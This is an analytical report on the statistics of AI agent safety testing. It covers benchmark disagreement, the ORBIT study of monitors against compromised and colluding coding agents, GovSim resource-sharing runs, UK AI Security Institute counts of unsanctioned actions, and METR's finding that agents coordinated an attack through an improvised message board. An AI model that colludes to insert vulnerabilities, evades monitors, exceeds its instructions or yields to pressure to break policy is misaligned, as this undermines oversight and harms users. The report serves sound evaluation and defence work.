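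*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. Identical rankings would give 1, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

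This result is weaker evidence than it looks. On InjecAgent, ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero, so the benchmark barely ranks them. The AgentDojo results are also surprising, because attacks succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, which uses different tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 9.5% to 12.5% of cases.

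One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scores are reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the benchmark's security score. But the documentation for the Inspect Evals *AgentDojo* software they used gives that score two opposite meanings: avoiding the attacker's goal, and the attack success rate. Li and colleagues argue that the high rates are genuine because four of AgentDojo's task areas rank the models alike, but those rankings would agree just as well if all the scores were reversed.

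Nobody has confirmed that the AgentDojo scores are reversed, but a reversal would change the conclusion. Recalculating W from the published scores of the 11 models with complete results, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19 for the scores as published and 0.56 with the AgentDojo column flipped. Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe of those 11 models on all four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' audit is therefore stronger evidence than these scores that benchmarks rank models differently.

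A model's score can depend on which version of a benchmark is used. Inspect Evals reports an attack success rate of 31.4% for GPT-4o on its version of AgentDojo, compared with 47.7% on the original leaderboard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two versions differ by about one percentage point. To rule out a favourable choice, a developer has to name the benchmark, its version and the scoring rule before the test, and then report every benchmark it ran. Running four benchmarks costs several times as much as running one, and the results may not give a single ranking.

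## What published multi-agent safety studies support

The table below applies these requirements to six studies of collusion, compromise that spreads between agents, shared-resource collapse and coordination failure. They come from a search for recent papers that describe their runs in enough detail to check. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common any weakness is in the field.

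*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares defences against compromised and colluding agents. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents use up a shared resource, and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeats part of that work. The other three studies are the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, the experiment with copies of one model by Zheng and colleagues, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

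| Study | Claim | Independent unit | Scenarios | Co-players | Runs per condition | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagag and colleagues | A monitor that stops one compromised agent doesn't stop colluding agents | Task | 50 coding tasks | Copies of one model | 50, one per task | 95% intervals |
| Piatti and colleagues | Only the most powerful models sustain a shared resource | Run | 3 | Copies of one model | 5 per scenario | 95% intervals |
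| Curvo and colleagues | The earlier results hold, and strong models influence weak ones | Run | 2 | Copies, and 5 mixed teams | 3 | Standard deviations |
| Ye and colleagues | The format of a persona changes cooperation | Run | 1 | Copies, and 4 simple programs | 30 | 95% intervals |
| Zheng and colleagues | Conversation changes agents that start as copies | Run | 2 | Copies of one model | 3 to 8 per scenario | p-values by run |
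| METR | Agents can coordinate an attack | The whole launch | 1 | The other agents in the launch | 1 | None |

Most of these studies test copies of one model with one another, unlike the Concordia contest, which used new co-players in its final evaluation.

### ORBIT: one monitor and two threats

ORBIT is software for testing teams of language-model agents under attack. It covers five families of scenarios: web browsing, coding, desktop use, customer service and the allocation of shared resources. It also includes four defences:

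- Security warnings in the agents' instructions.
- A monitor, which is a smaller language model that scores each action on its own and blocks suspicious ones.
- A guardian, which works like the monitor but also sees the agent's earlier actions.
- A "dual-LLM" design, in which a second model without tools summarises outside content before the acting agent reads it.

The main experiment used 50 coding tasks. In each, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed separate faults in the same software. In one condition, a single compromised agent secretly tried to add a security weakness, and in another, agents colluded to add one.

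| Defence | Compromised agent succeeds | Colluding agents succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security warnings | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% |

The monitor lowered the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 46 to 74. Fifty tasks are more than enough to detect an effect this large. The interval treats the tasks as independent, although tasks from the same software project may resemble each other. If the 50 tasks came from ten projects and the intraclass correlation were 0.2, the margin of error would grow from 14 points to about 19, and the effect would still be clear.

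Against colluding agents, the monitor changed the success rate by 0 points, with an interval of −14 to +14. That margin implies a standard error of 14/1.96, or 7.1 points, so the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect is 2.80 × 7.1, or about 20 points, such as a fall from 30% to 10%. If the monitor had halved the rate from 30% to 15%, the experiment would have found a significant difference only about 56% of the time.

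Although the average change was zero, the width of the interval implies that about 12 to 14 of the 50 tasks ended differently with and without the monitor, half in each direction. Each task was run once per condition, so these differences could come from the monitor or from ordinary variation between runs.

The results still support the paper's main conclusion, that the monitor's protection against a compromised agent doesn't carry over to colluding agents. The monitor prevented five-sixths of the compromised agent's successes. Preventing the same proportion of the colluding agents' successes would have cut their rate from 30% to 5%, a fall of 25 points, which is well outside the interval. Hagag and colleagues subtract one effect from the other and report a gap of 60 points. That figure exaggerates the contrast, because even a perfect defence could lower a 30% rate by only 30 points.

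The monitor's records also show that it intervened repeatedly in the runs with a compromised agent but found almost nothing to block in the collusion runs. However, the detection instructions printed in the paper cover injected instructions and compromised agents, not collusion, so a monitor told to look for collusion might do better. The attacks also followed fixed templates, so the 50 tasks are a much better sample of software faults than of ways to collude.

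A larger test would be affordable. Running 50 tasks in one condition cost about $41. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 200 tasks, which would cost roughly $330 to run in both conditions. Finding enough tasks would be harder. The source collection contains about 500 faults, enough for only about 125 tasks if each task combines four faults and no fault is reused.

In the browsing tests, some models carried out so few harmful requests without a defence that even a perfect defence could not have produced a statistically significant improvement. GPT-5.4 carried out 3 of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 5 of 100. If a defence had reduced these to 0, the p-values would have been about 0.25 and 0.06. The lack of a significant improvement for these two models is therefore not evidence against the defences.

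Each of the four defences lowered the rate for Qwen3-235B, the most vulnerable of the three models in this comparison, from 36% to between 7% and 10%. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because GPT-4o judged the undefended runs and GPT-4.1 judged the defended ones. The change of judge probably doesn't explain a fall of at least 26 points, since changing the judge in the MM-ToolSandBox study moved one agent's success rate by 12 points.

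### Equivalence testing

"No measurable effect" means that a test didn't detect an effect. The claim that there is no effect, or only one too small to matter, is stronger and needs its own evidence. Hagag and colleagues usually distinguish the two, but in one place they make the stronger claim, writing that the monitor "provides no protection against collusion".

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence testing for results that are not significant. Their paper concerns experiments on how much AI helps people cause harm, but the method works for any comparison. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter:

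1. Before the test, the tester chooses a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter.
2. One test checks whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin.
3. A second test checks whether they rule out a rise as large as the margin.
4. The tester claims equivalence only if both tests succeed.

With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. For the monitor and the colluding agents, the 90% interval is about −12 to +12 points.

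| Margin | Do ORBIT's 50 tasks show equivalence? | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | No | about 870 |
| 10 points | No | about 220 |
| 15 points | Yes | about 97 |

The last column assumes that the monitor truly has no effect and that the tasks vary as much as the original 50. The result passes with a margin of 15 points, but that margin would be hard to justify, because a defence that lowered collusion from 30% to 16% would count as having no effect. A tester also has to set the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards they can always choose one that the result meets.

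The same problem affects claims that a defence does not reduce performance. In runs without an attack, the monitor lowered the agents' completion rate by 3.5 points, with an interval ranging from a 9.0-point fall to a 2.0-point rise. Hagag and colleagues call this statistically unchanged, but the interval almost reaches the 9.2-point loss that they report as a real drawback of the dual-LLM design.

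Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so safety studies should aim for 95% power instead of 80%. At 95% power, ORBIT's collusion comparison could detect only effects of about 26 percentage points or more, which is nearly all of the 30% baseline.

### Spreading compromise and false consensus

ORBIT also measures how many agents take part in an attack. A judge gives each agent 0 if it refuses, 0.5 if it plans harmful steps and 1 if it carries them out, and the software averages these scores over the team. For Qwen3-235B in the browsing tests, the average was 0.40 for an agent working alone and 0.64 for a team with a coordinator.

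This doesn't show that harmful behaviour spread from one agent to another. The harmful request came from the user, so several agents may have followed it independently. To measure spread, a tester would have to compare agents that receive messages from a compromised agent with agents that don't.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, study how beliefs spread. In their simplified model, every agent starts with an independent estimate of some quantity and then adjusts it after hearing from others. If agent i's first estimate ends up with weight qᵢ in the group's answer, and the weights add up to 1, the group's effective sample size is

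1/(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

The effective sample size equals the number of agents when all agents have equal weight, but it can be much smaller when a few dominate. Suppose 19 agents exchange messages only with one coordinator, and each agent gives equal attention to everyone it hears from. In the model, the coordinator's first estimate ends up with half the total weight. The effective sample size is about 3.8, and it stays below 4 no matter how many agents join. If 18 of 20 agents in such a system come to believe a false claim, the result may therefore reflect little more than the coordinator's mistake.

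### GovSim and its reruns

Piatti and colleagues created GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource. In the fishing scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. A run counts as a survival if the fish last 12 months. The other two scenarios, about grazing and pollution, use the same arithmetic.

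Each model played every scenario with five seeds, for 15 runs in total. GPT-4o survived in 8 of them, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Many smaller models never survived. The difference between 8 and 0 survivals in 15 runs is significant (p ≈ 0.002). The data therefore support the claim that some models do better than others, but not a ranking of the top three. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's survival rate is 30% to 75%, and distinguishing it from GPT-4-turbo would take about 220 runs of each.

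Even that interval is valid only if the 15 runs were independent. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so runs of the same scenario may have been very similar. If so, the results contain little more information than one run of each of the three scenarios.

Piatti and colleagues also added a selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents. The number of runs in which the group survived fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 55 percentage points to a rise of about 15. The evidence that the newcomer made the catches less equal is stronger, because the equality score fell from 94.4 (with a margin of error of 3.1) to 71.7.

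Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per condition. One of the two conclusions they checked was that only the largest models can sustain the resource. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again survived in every run, and the smaller models again failed in every run. Three survivals in three runs are consistent with a true survival rate as low as 37%, but they are enough to confirm a difference this large between models.

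The first conclusion did not hold in a new scenario. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates must remove, and describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Of the 11 models they tested in both, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every rubbish run. Llama-3-8B lasted 2 months in every fishing run and 12 in every rubbish run. Five models failed every fishing run but survived every rubbish run, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with only one new scenario, we can't tell whether the cause is the unpleasantness of rubbish, the familiarity of household chores or something else in the wording.

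The second conclusion was that agents cooperate better when told to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. This also held for several models. Of the nine models that failed without the instruction, four survived every run with it, but two Llama-2 models still failed in the first month. The instruction also tells agents how much they can take before the resource starts to shrink, so the improvement may come from that number rather than the moral principle. Consistent with this, Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that instructions with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

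In Curvo and colleagues' experiments with mixed teams, survival depended heavily on the co-players. One GPT-4o-mini agent with four DeepSeek-V3 agents survived 12 months in every run, but with four GPT-4-turbo agents it never lasted that long. A team of three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 3, 4 and 12 months in its three runs. The 95% interval for that team's average survival time covers the whole possible range, so we can infer almost nothing about how long it typically survives.

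The reporting also makes the evidence harder to judge. The paper states that the new experiments used five runs per model, but some of their survival rates are 0.3. Five runs can give a rate of 0.2 or 0.4 but not 0.3, whereas one survival in three runs rounds to 0.3. The paper reports that translating the instructions into Japanese had no significant effect, but it gives no measure of variation for those results. GPT-4o survived 11 months with the Japanese instructions, so it failed under the 12-month rule.

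Later studies of shared resources use similar numbers of runs. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses five complete runs of GovSim per condition. With five runs each, a difference in survival between two conditions is significant only if at least four more runs survive in one than in the other. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), in which four agents share scarce power, uses ten runs for each combination of model, experiment and resource level. Its three resource scenarios are versions of one template, differing only in their starting amounts. Scores from different GovSim studies aren't always comparable. *Theory of Scene* (2026), for instance, removes the discussion between rounds.

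### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs.

If the run is the independent unit, the failure rate is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 14%. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, which overstates the share of runs that failed because some runs had more than one such action. If the 19 actions had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 18 different runs. They occurred in only 10, which suggests that one unsanctioned action makes another more likely, or that some runs offer more opportunities for them.

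The interval is too narrow if the runs shared a memory or a server, or if many repeated the same few scenarios. If the 122 runs came from six scenarios with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be about 4.9. The runs would then be equivalent to about 25 independent runs, and the interval would widen to about 2% to 25%. If all 10 failing runs came from one scenario, the result would mainly describe that scenario.

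The rate also depends on how the testers chose the situations. The 8% figure may be much higher than the rate in ordinary work if they looked for situations that tempt a model to exceed its instructions, or too low if ordinary work contains temptations that the test lacked. Either way, the 10 runs support the claim that unsanctioned actions can happen.

### What exploratory case studies find

A planned test counts only the failures its designers define in advance. Before July 2026, a tester would have had little reason to count folder names in a package repository as messages between agents. METR found the improvised message board by reading what the agents had written and done. A test with 10,000 runs that scored only whether each agent solved its task could have recorded the same behaviour as ordinary failures and successes.

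Case studies can also suggest why a failure occurs. Curvo and colleagues noticed agents in the rubbish scenario discussing a rota for taking out the rubbish, which never came up in the fishing scenario. Survival rates would not have revealed this difference, which may explain the better results in the rubbish scenario. A tester could check this by forbidding rotas in one condition. Hagag and colleagues read transcripts and saw that the dual-LLM design removed some of the signals between colluding agents. They present this as a hypothesis for why collusion fell from 30% to 24%, because the fall was not significant.

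Case studies are poor evidence of how often something happens, because investigators are free to follow the most striking events and stop when they have an explanation. Someone who reads 200 transcripts without a fixed question will also find some odd pattern by chance. To estimate the rate of a failure found this way, testers need new runs and a definition of the failure written before they look at those runs.

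## The minimum evidence for each kind of claim

A failure found by reading transcripts can support an existence claim. The other four kinds of claim need a planned test, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | What should accompany it | Smallest numbers that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A failing run that someone else has reproduced, with its full record | 1 reproduced run |
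| Rate | Runs that nobody selected by outcome, and a two-sided interval | 97 runs for a margin of 10 points, 385 for 5 points |
| Comparison | The same scenarios for both versions, an interval for the difference, and the minimum detectable effect | 4 runs of each version for any significant result, 435 to tell 10% from 5% |
| Limit | A limit chosen before the test, and an upper bound below it | 59 clean runs for 5%, 299 for 1% |
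| Generalisation | A sample of scenarios and co-players from the target population, and an interval calculated across them | 6 scenarios for a comparison, 59 clean ones for a 5% limit |

An existence claim needs only one failing run, but someone else has to reproduce it to rule out a scoring error.

A rate claim needs an interval because very different true rates can produce the same observed rate. The width of the interval depends on p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so a margin of w takes at most about

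1.96² × 0.25/w²

runs. A company that has no idea of its failure rate can therefore plan for 97 or 385 runs and be confident of getting the margin it wants.

A comparison needs to report its minimum detectable effect. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether there was no difference or the test was too small to find one. A claim that a new version is no worse also needs a margin chosen in advance, as in an equivalence test.

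The tester has to choose the limit before the test because almost any result is below some limit.

A generalisation claim needs a sample of scenarios because more runs of the same ones provide no evidence about others. A comparison needs at least six scenarios to reach significance at the 5% level in a simple test. If two versions are equally safe, each has an equal chance of doing better in any scenario (ignoring ties), so the chance that one of them does better in all M scenarios is 2/2ᴹ, which is 6.3% for five scenarios and 3.1% for six. Tests that assume a particular pattern of variation can reach significance with fewer scenarios, but a handful is too few to check that assumption.

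The same reasoning applies to co-players. If ten randomly drawn sellers cause no failures, the failure rate across all sellers could still be as high as 26%, however many runs the company makes with each of the ten. This would happen if some sellers always cause a failure and the rest never do.

These numbers are calculated from thresholds that someone has to choose. The 95% confidence level, the 5% significance level and the 80% target for power are conventions. Supporting a 1% limit takes 299 clean runs at 95% confidence, but 230 would be enough at 90%. The 1% limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so it should depend on how much harm an unsafe deal would do.

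### What "no failures in 300 observations" can mean

Testers should state the target population and the independent unit for every claim. They should also give the number of scenarios, sets of co-players and runs, list every exclusion, and state how many configurations they tried. Without these details, a reader can't interpret even a simple result, such as the purchasing company reporting "no unsafe deals in 300 observations".

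| What the company did | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ran 300 randomly drawn orders once each, with a new randomly drawn seller each time | 1% | Orders and sellers like these |
| Ran 300 randomly drawn orders once each, always with the same sellers | 1% | Orders like these, with the same sellers |
| Ran one order 300 times | 1% | This order, with the same sellers |
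| Ran one order three times and counted 100 messages in each run | 63% | This order, with the same sellers |
| Tried ten versions on one order, 300 runs each, and reported one without failures | 1.8% | This order, with the same sellers |
| Ran one order 330 times and left out 30 stalled runs | about 12% | This order, with the same sellers |

The company has to calculate the interval across runs for a claim about one order, and across orders for a claim about orders in general.

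### Reading the logs

These limits are valid only if the scoring is correct. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators can't know this from pass or fail results alone and must also examine the logs, which record what an agent received, did and produced.

Kirgis and colleagues' main example is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. They used the logs of 13 models to find errors in 25 of the tasks. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5, the probability that five attempts all succeed, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

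These averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the excluded tasks. The search began with tasks that almost no model solved, so excluding them would have raised the average even if some had been hard but not faulty. But the researchers checked each task by hand, and another group had independently found many of the same faults.

The logs also showed a safety difference that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores.

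How carefully an evaluator must classify the logs depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed cases may be enough to show that agents sometimes delete databases, so the search should aim to miss as few cases as possible. A claim about what causes a failure requires more careful classification, because both missed cases and false alarms can bias the result.

A limit claim can require the company to read many runs. If an automated judge marks 299 runs as safe and the company reads a random 59 of them without finding a missed failure, those 59 runs alone support a limit of 5%. To support a limit of 1%, the company has to read all 299 or measure what share of failures the judge detects.

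Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing more runs. This is plausible when the scoring may be wrong, because more runs would repeat the error. But once the scoring is sound, only more runs or scenarios can narrow the confidence interval.

Most of their examples involve single agents. In a multi-agent system, the log must also include the messages between agents and any files, memory or services they share, such as the package repository in the Hugging Face incident.

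### The audit card

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues were part of an argument that stronger claims need stronger checks. They distinguish simulations that suggest a hypothesis, simulations that explain why something happens and simulations that guide policy, with the highest standard for policy. Their "audit card" has five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. List the design choices that could affect it, and mark which ones belong to the situation that the claim describes.
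3. Record in advance which choices the test will vary and what result would leave the claim intact.
4. Report how much the outcome changed.
5. State where the claim holds.

The verdict is "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive". If the purchasing agents fail more often with dishonest sellers, the claim that they are safe is scope-limited, because dishonest sellers are part of the situation. If they fail more often when an engineer turns their instructions into a bullet list, the claim is implementation-sensitive.

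The card doesn't specify how many runs to make. Ye and colleagues also ask that even exploratory results not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. This requirement makes sense for simulations of human society, where such a result may reveal little about people, but it is too strict for an existence claim about safety. If the agents sign unsafe deals only when their instructions are in a bullet list, the failure still counts when the company uses a bullet list.

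### The price of 95% power

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, which would raise the number of runs needed to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one. Each version would need 719 runs instead of 435. They apply this standard to the smallest effect that would matter for safety, so the number of runs needed depends heavily on how small that effect is.

They also warn that strict corrections for multiple tests, such as the Bonferroni correction, can hide real risks, and ask researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values. This advice suits studies that look for a danger, because a correction makes the danger harder to detect. But when a company tries to show its system is safe, leaving out the correction would make the system look safer than the evidence supports.

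### Official guidance

Official guidance generally leaves the sample size to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The paper recommends using power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items and weighing the number of items and trials against their cost. It also advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements and, if they adjust a test between attempts, to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A reader could use this record to count the configurations tried.

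However, the guidance excludes tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. The purchasing company's test falls under all three exclusions, although the guidance says its practices also apply to many tests of agents.

The guidance builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems and includes practices for analysing and reporting results. The draft is voluntary, and its comment period ended in March 2026.

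PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST also warned against reading too much into early results from its own testing programme, which began in summer 2026, because the programme has relatively few datasets and tasks.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, it requires evaluations with internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that are a good guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. It lists "large enough sample sizes", statistical power, repeated runs and detailed inspection of logs only as examples of how a developer may demonstrate internal validity. It sets no minimum number of runs, but describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations.

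The code lists collusion, mis-coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk, but its appendix on evaluations has no specific requirements for testing several agents together. The recitals, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, state that the safety chapter applies to providers of models and "not AI systems", but that developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build the model into. The chapter also allows lighter evaluations during development, which don't have to meet the appendix's standards.

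| Proposal | Minimum number of runs | Does it address interacting agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | Yes, in simulations of human behaviour |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Enough for 95% power | No, it concerns people using a model |
| Kirgis and colleagues | None | Only in passing |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | None, but recommends power analysis | No, it excludes tests of agents |
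| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | None | Names the risks but sets no specific test |

Of these proposals, only the audit card is designed for systems of interacting agents, and it wasn't written for safety testing.

### Fixed minimums or precision set for each claim

A regulator could instead require a fixed number, such as 300 runs for every safety claim. Anyone could check compliance in minutes, and a developer couldn't lower the standard after seeing the results. Gorsane and colleagues' default of ten training runs has the same advantages.

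A fixed minimum number of runs doesn't suit every claim, because the number needed ranged from 58 to 3,213 runs of each version in the comparisons calculated earlier. A fixed minimum is also easy to meet with poor evidence, such as 300 runs that all use the chair order when the claim is about all orders.

The alternative is to set the required precision separately for each claim. This fits the evidence better but gives the developer more discretion. The company can choose a limit of 20%, which requires only 14 clean runs, and it can also choose an easy set of orders as its target population.

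Official bodies have mostly moved away from fixed requirements. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and strengthened reporting commitments instead. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer NIST draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations, including for agents, instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

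A reasonable compromise is to fix the reporting requirements and let the sample size depend on the claim. Every developer would have to report the same details, and a claim with too few runs to support it, such as a 1% limit based on 200 clean runs, would fail automatically. Whoever bears the risk should set the limit and the target population, and both should be recorded, with a date, before the test. At the purchasing company, this could be the finance department rather than the engineers who built the agents. Some judgment would still be needed, because no formula can determine whether the target population matches the orders the agents will handle.

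### Reducing the cost

The main objection to these requirements is their cost. In *AgentAssay*, a method for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per run, each check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But the cost per run varies widely. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each.

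A narrower claim can reduce the cost. The estimate of 5,000 runs assumes that the company wants a separate result for each of the 50 scenarios. If it only needs to detect a fall in their average success rate from 90% to 80%, about 215 runs of each version are enough, which would cost about $2,000 to $6,500 at the same prices. But this test could miss a scenario that went from never failing to always failing, because that would lower the average by only 2 points.

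The company can also narrow the claim to certain orders, such as repeat purchases from known sellers. This helps only if the company actually limits the agents to those orders. Otherwise, the test is easier to run but too narrow to support the company's decision.

Running both versions on the same scenarios, called pairing, reduces the number of runs needed for a comparison, but the reduction can be small. Pairing cuts the number of scenarios needed by 36% when each version runs every scenario ten times, given the standard deviations used above (0.2 between scenarios and 0.4 between runs) and a correlation of 0.5 between the versions' failure rates. With one run per scenario, the reduction is only 10%, because most of the variation is then due to chance differences between runs. Giving both versions the same random seed may not help much, since a single changed message can alter the rest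 of the run. Pairing does not help with a claim about the failure rate of one system.

Early stopping saves the most runs when the true failure rate is far from the limit. Bhardwaj reports that a sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78%. The saving is smaller when the company makes many runs in parallel before it sees any results. Stopping early can also distort the observed failure rate, because a test that ends after a cluster of failures tends to overstate the true rate.

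Bhardwaj also compares patterns in the agents' behaviour, such as which tools they use. The comparison detected 86% of changes in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a change in safety, so the method is better for deciding when to run a safety test than for replacing one.

When a company lacks the resources to run every check, Ye and colleagues suggest that it test the design choices most likely to affect the claim and report which ones it left untested.

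### A completed evidence statement

The purchasing company's original claim was that its system is safe to use, based on 20 runs without an unsafe deal. Suppose its records also show two stalled runs and three earlier versions of the agents' instructions. A completed evidence statement might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | The system is safe to use. |
| Kind of claim | Limit |
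| Unsafe outcome | A contract that exceeds $40,000 or is with a seller that fails the fraud check |
| Limit chosen before the test | 5% of runs |
| Target population | Runs of this order with these sellers |
| Independent unit | The run, with memory cleared before each one |
| Scenarios | 1, an order for 500 office chairs |
| Co-player sets | 1, three sellers simulated by one language model |
| Runs | 22 started, 20 finished |
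| Unsafe deals | 0 in the finished runs |
| Exclusions | None. Two runs stalled before the agents reached a decision, and the analysis counts them both ways. |
| Configurations tried | 4 versions of the instructions, the maximum set in advance, with 22 new runs of each |
| Logs read | All 22, with no missed failures |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 18% if the stalled runs count as safe, 32% if they count as unsafe |
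| Verdict | Unresolved |

The upper limits are higher than the 13.9% for 20 clean runs mainly because the company tried four versions. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit for 22 clean runs is 1 − 0.0125^(1/22), or 18%. Counting the two stalled runs as unsafe raises the limit to 32%.

The company can now replace its original claim with one that matches the evidence:

In a test with one order for 500 office chairs and three simulated sellers, the agents signed no unsafe deals in 20 finished runs. Two other runs stalled. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 32%. This bound applies only to the order and sellers tested.

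The company could support its 5% limit for the chair order with 59 new runs of the chosen version, if none of them failed. To claim a failure rate below 1% for orders in general, it could draw 299 orders at random from its past records and run each one once with a different, randomly drawn seller. If none of these runs ended in an unsafe deal, the claim would cover orders and sellers like those in the sample, but not sellers who later adapt to the agents.
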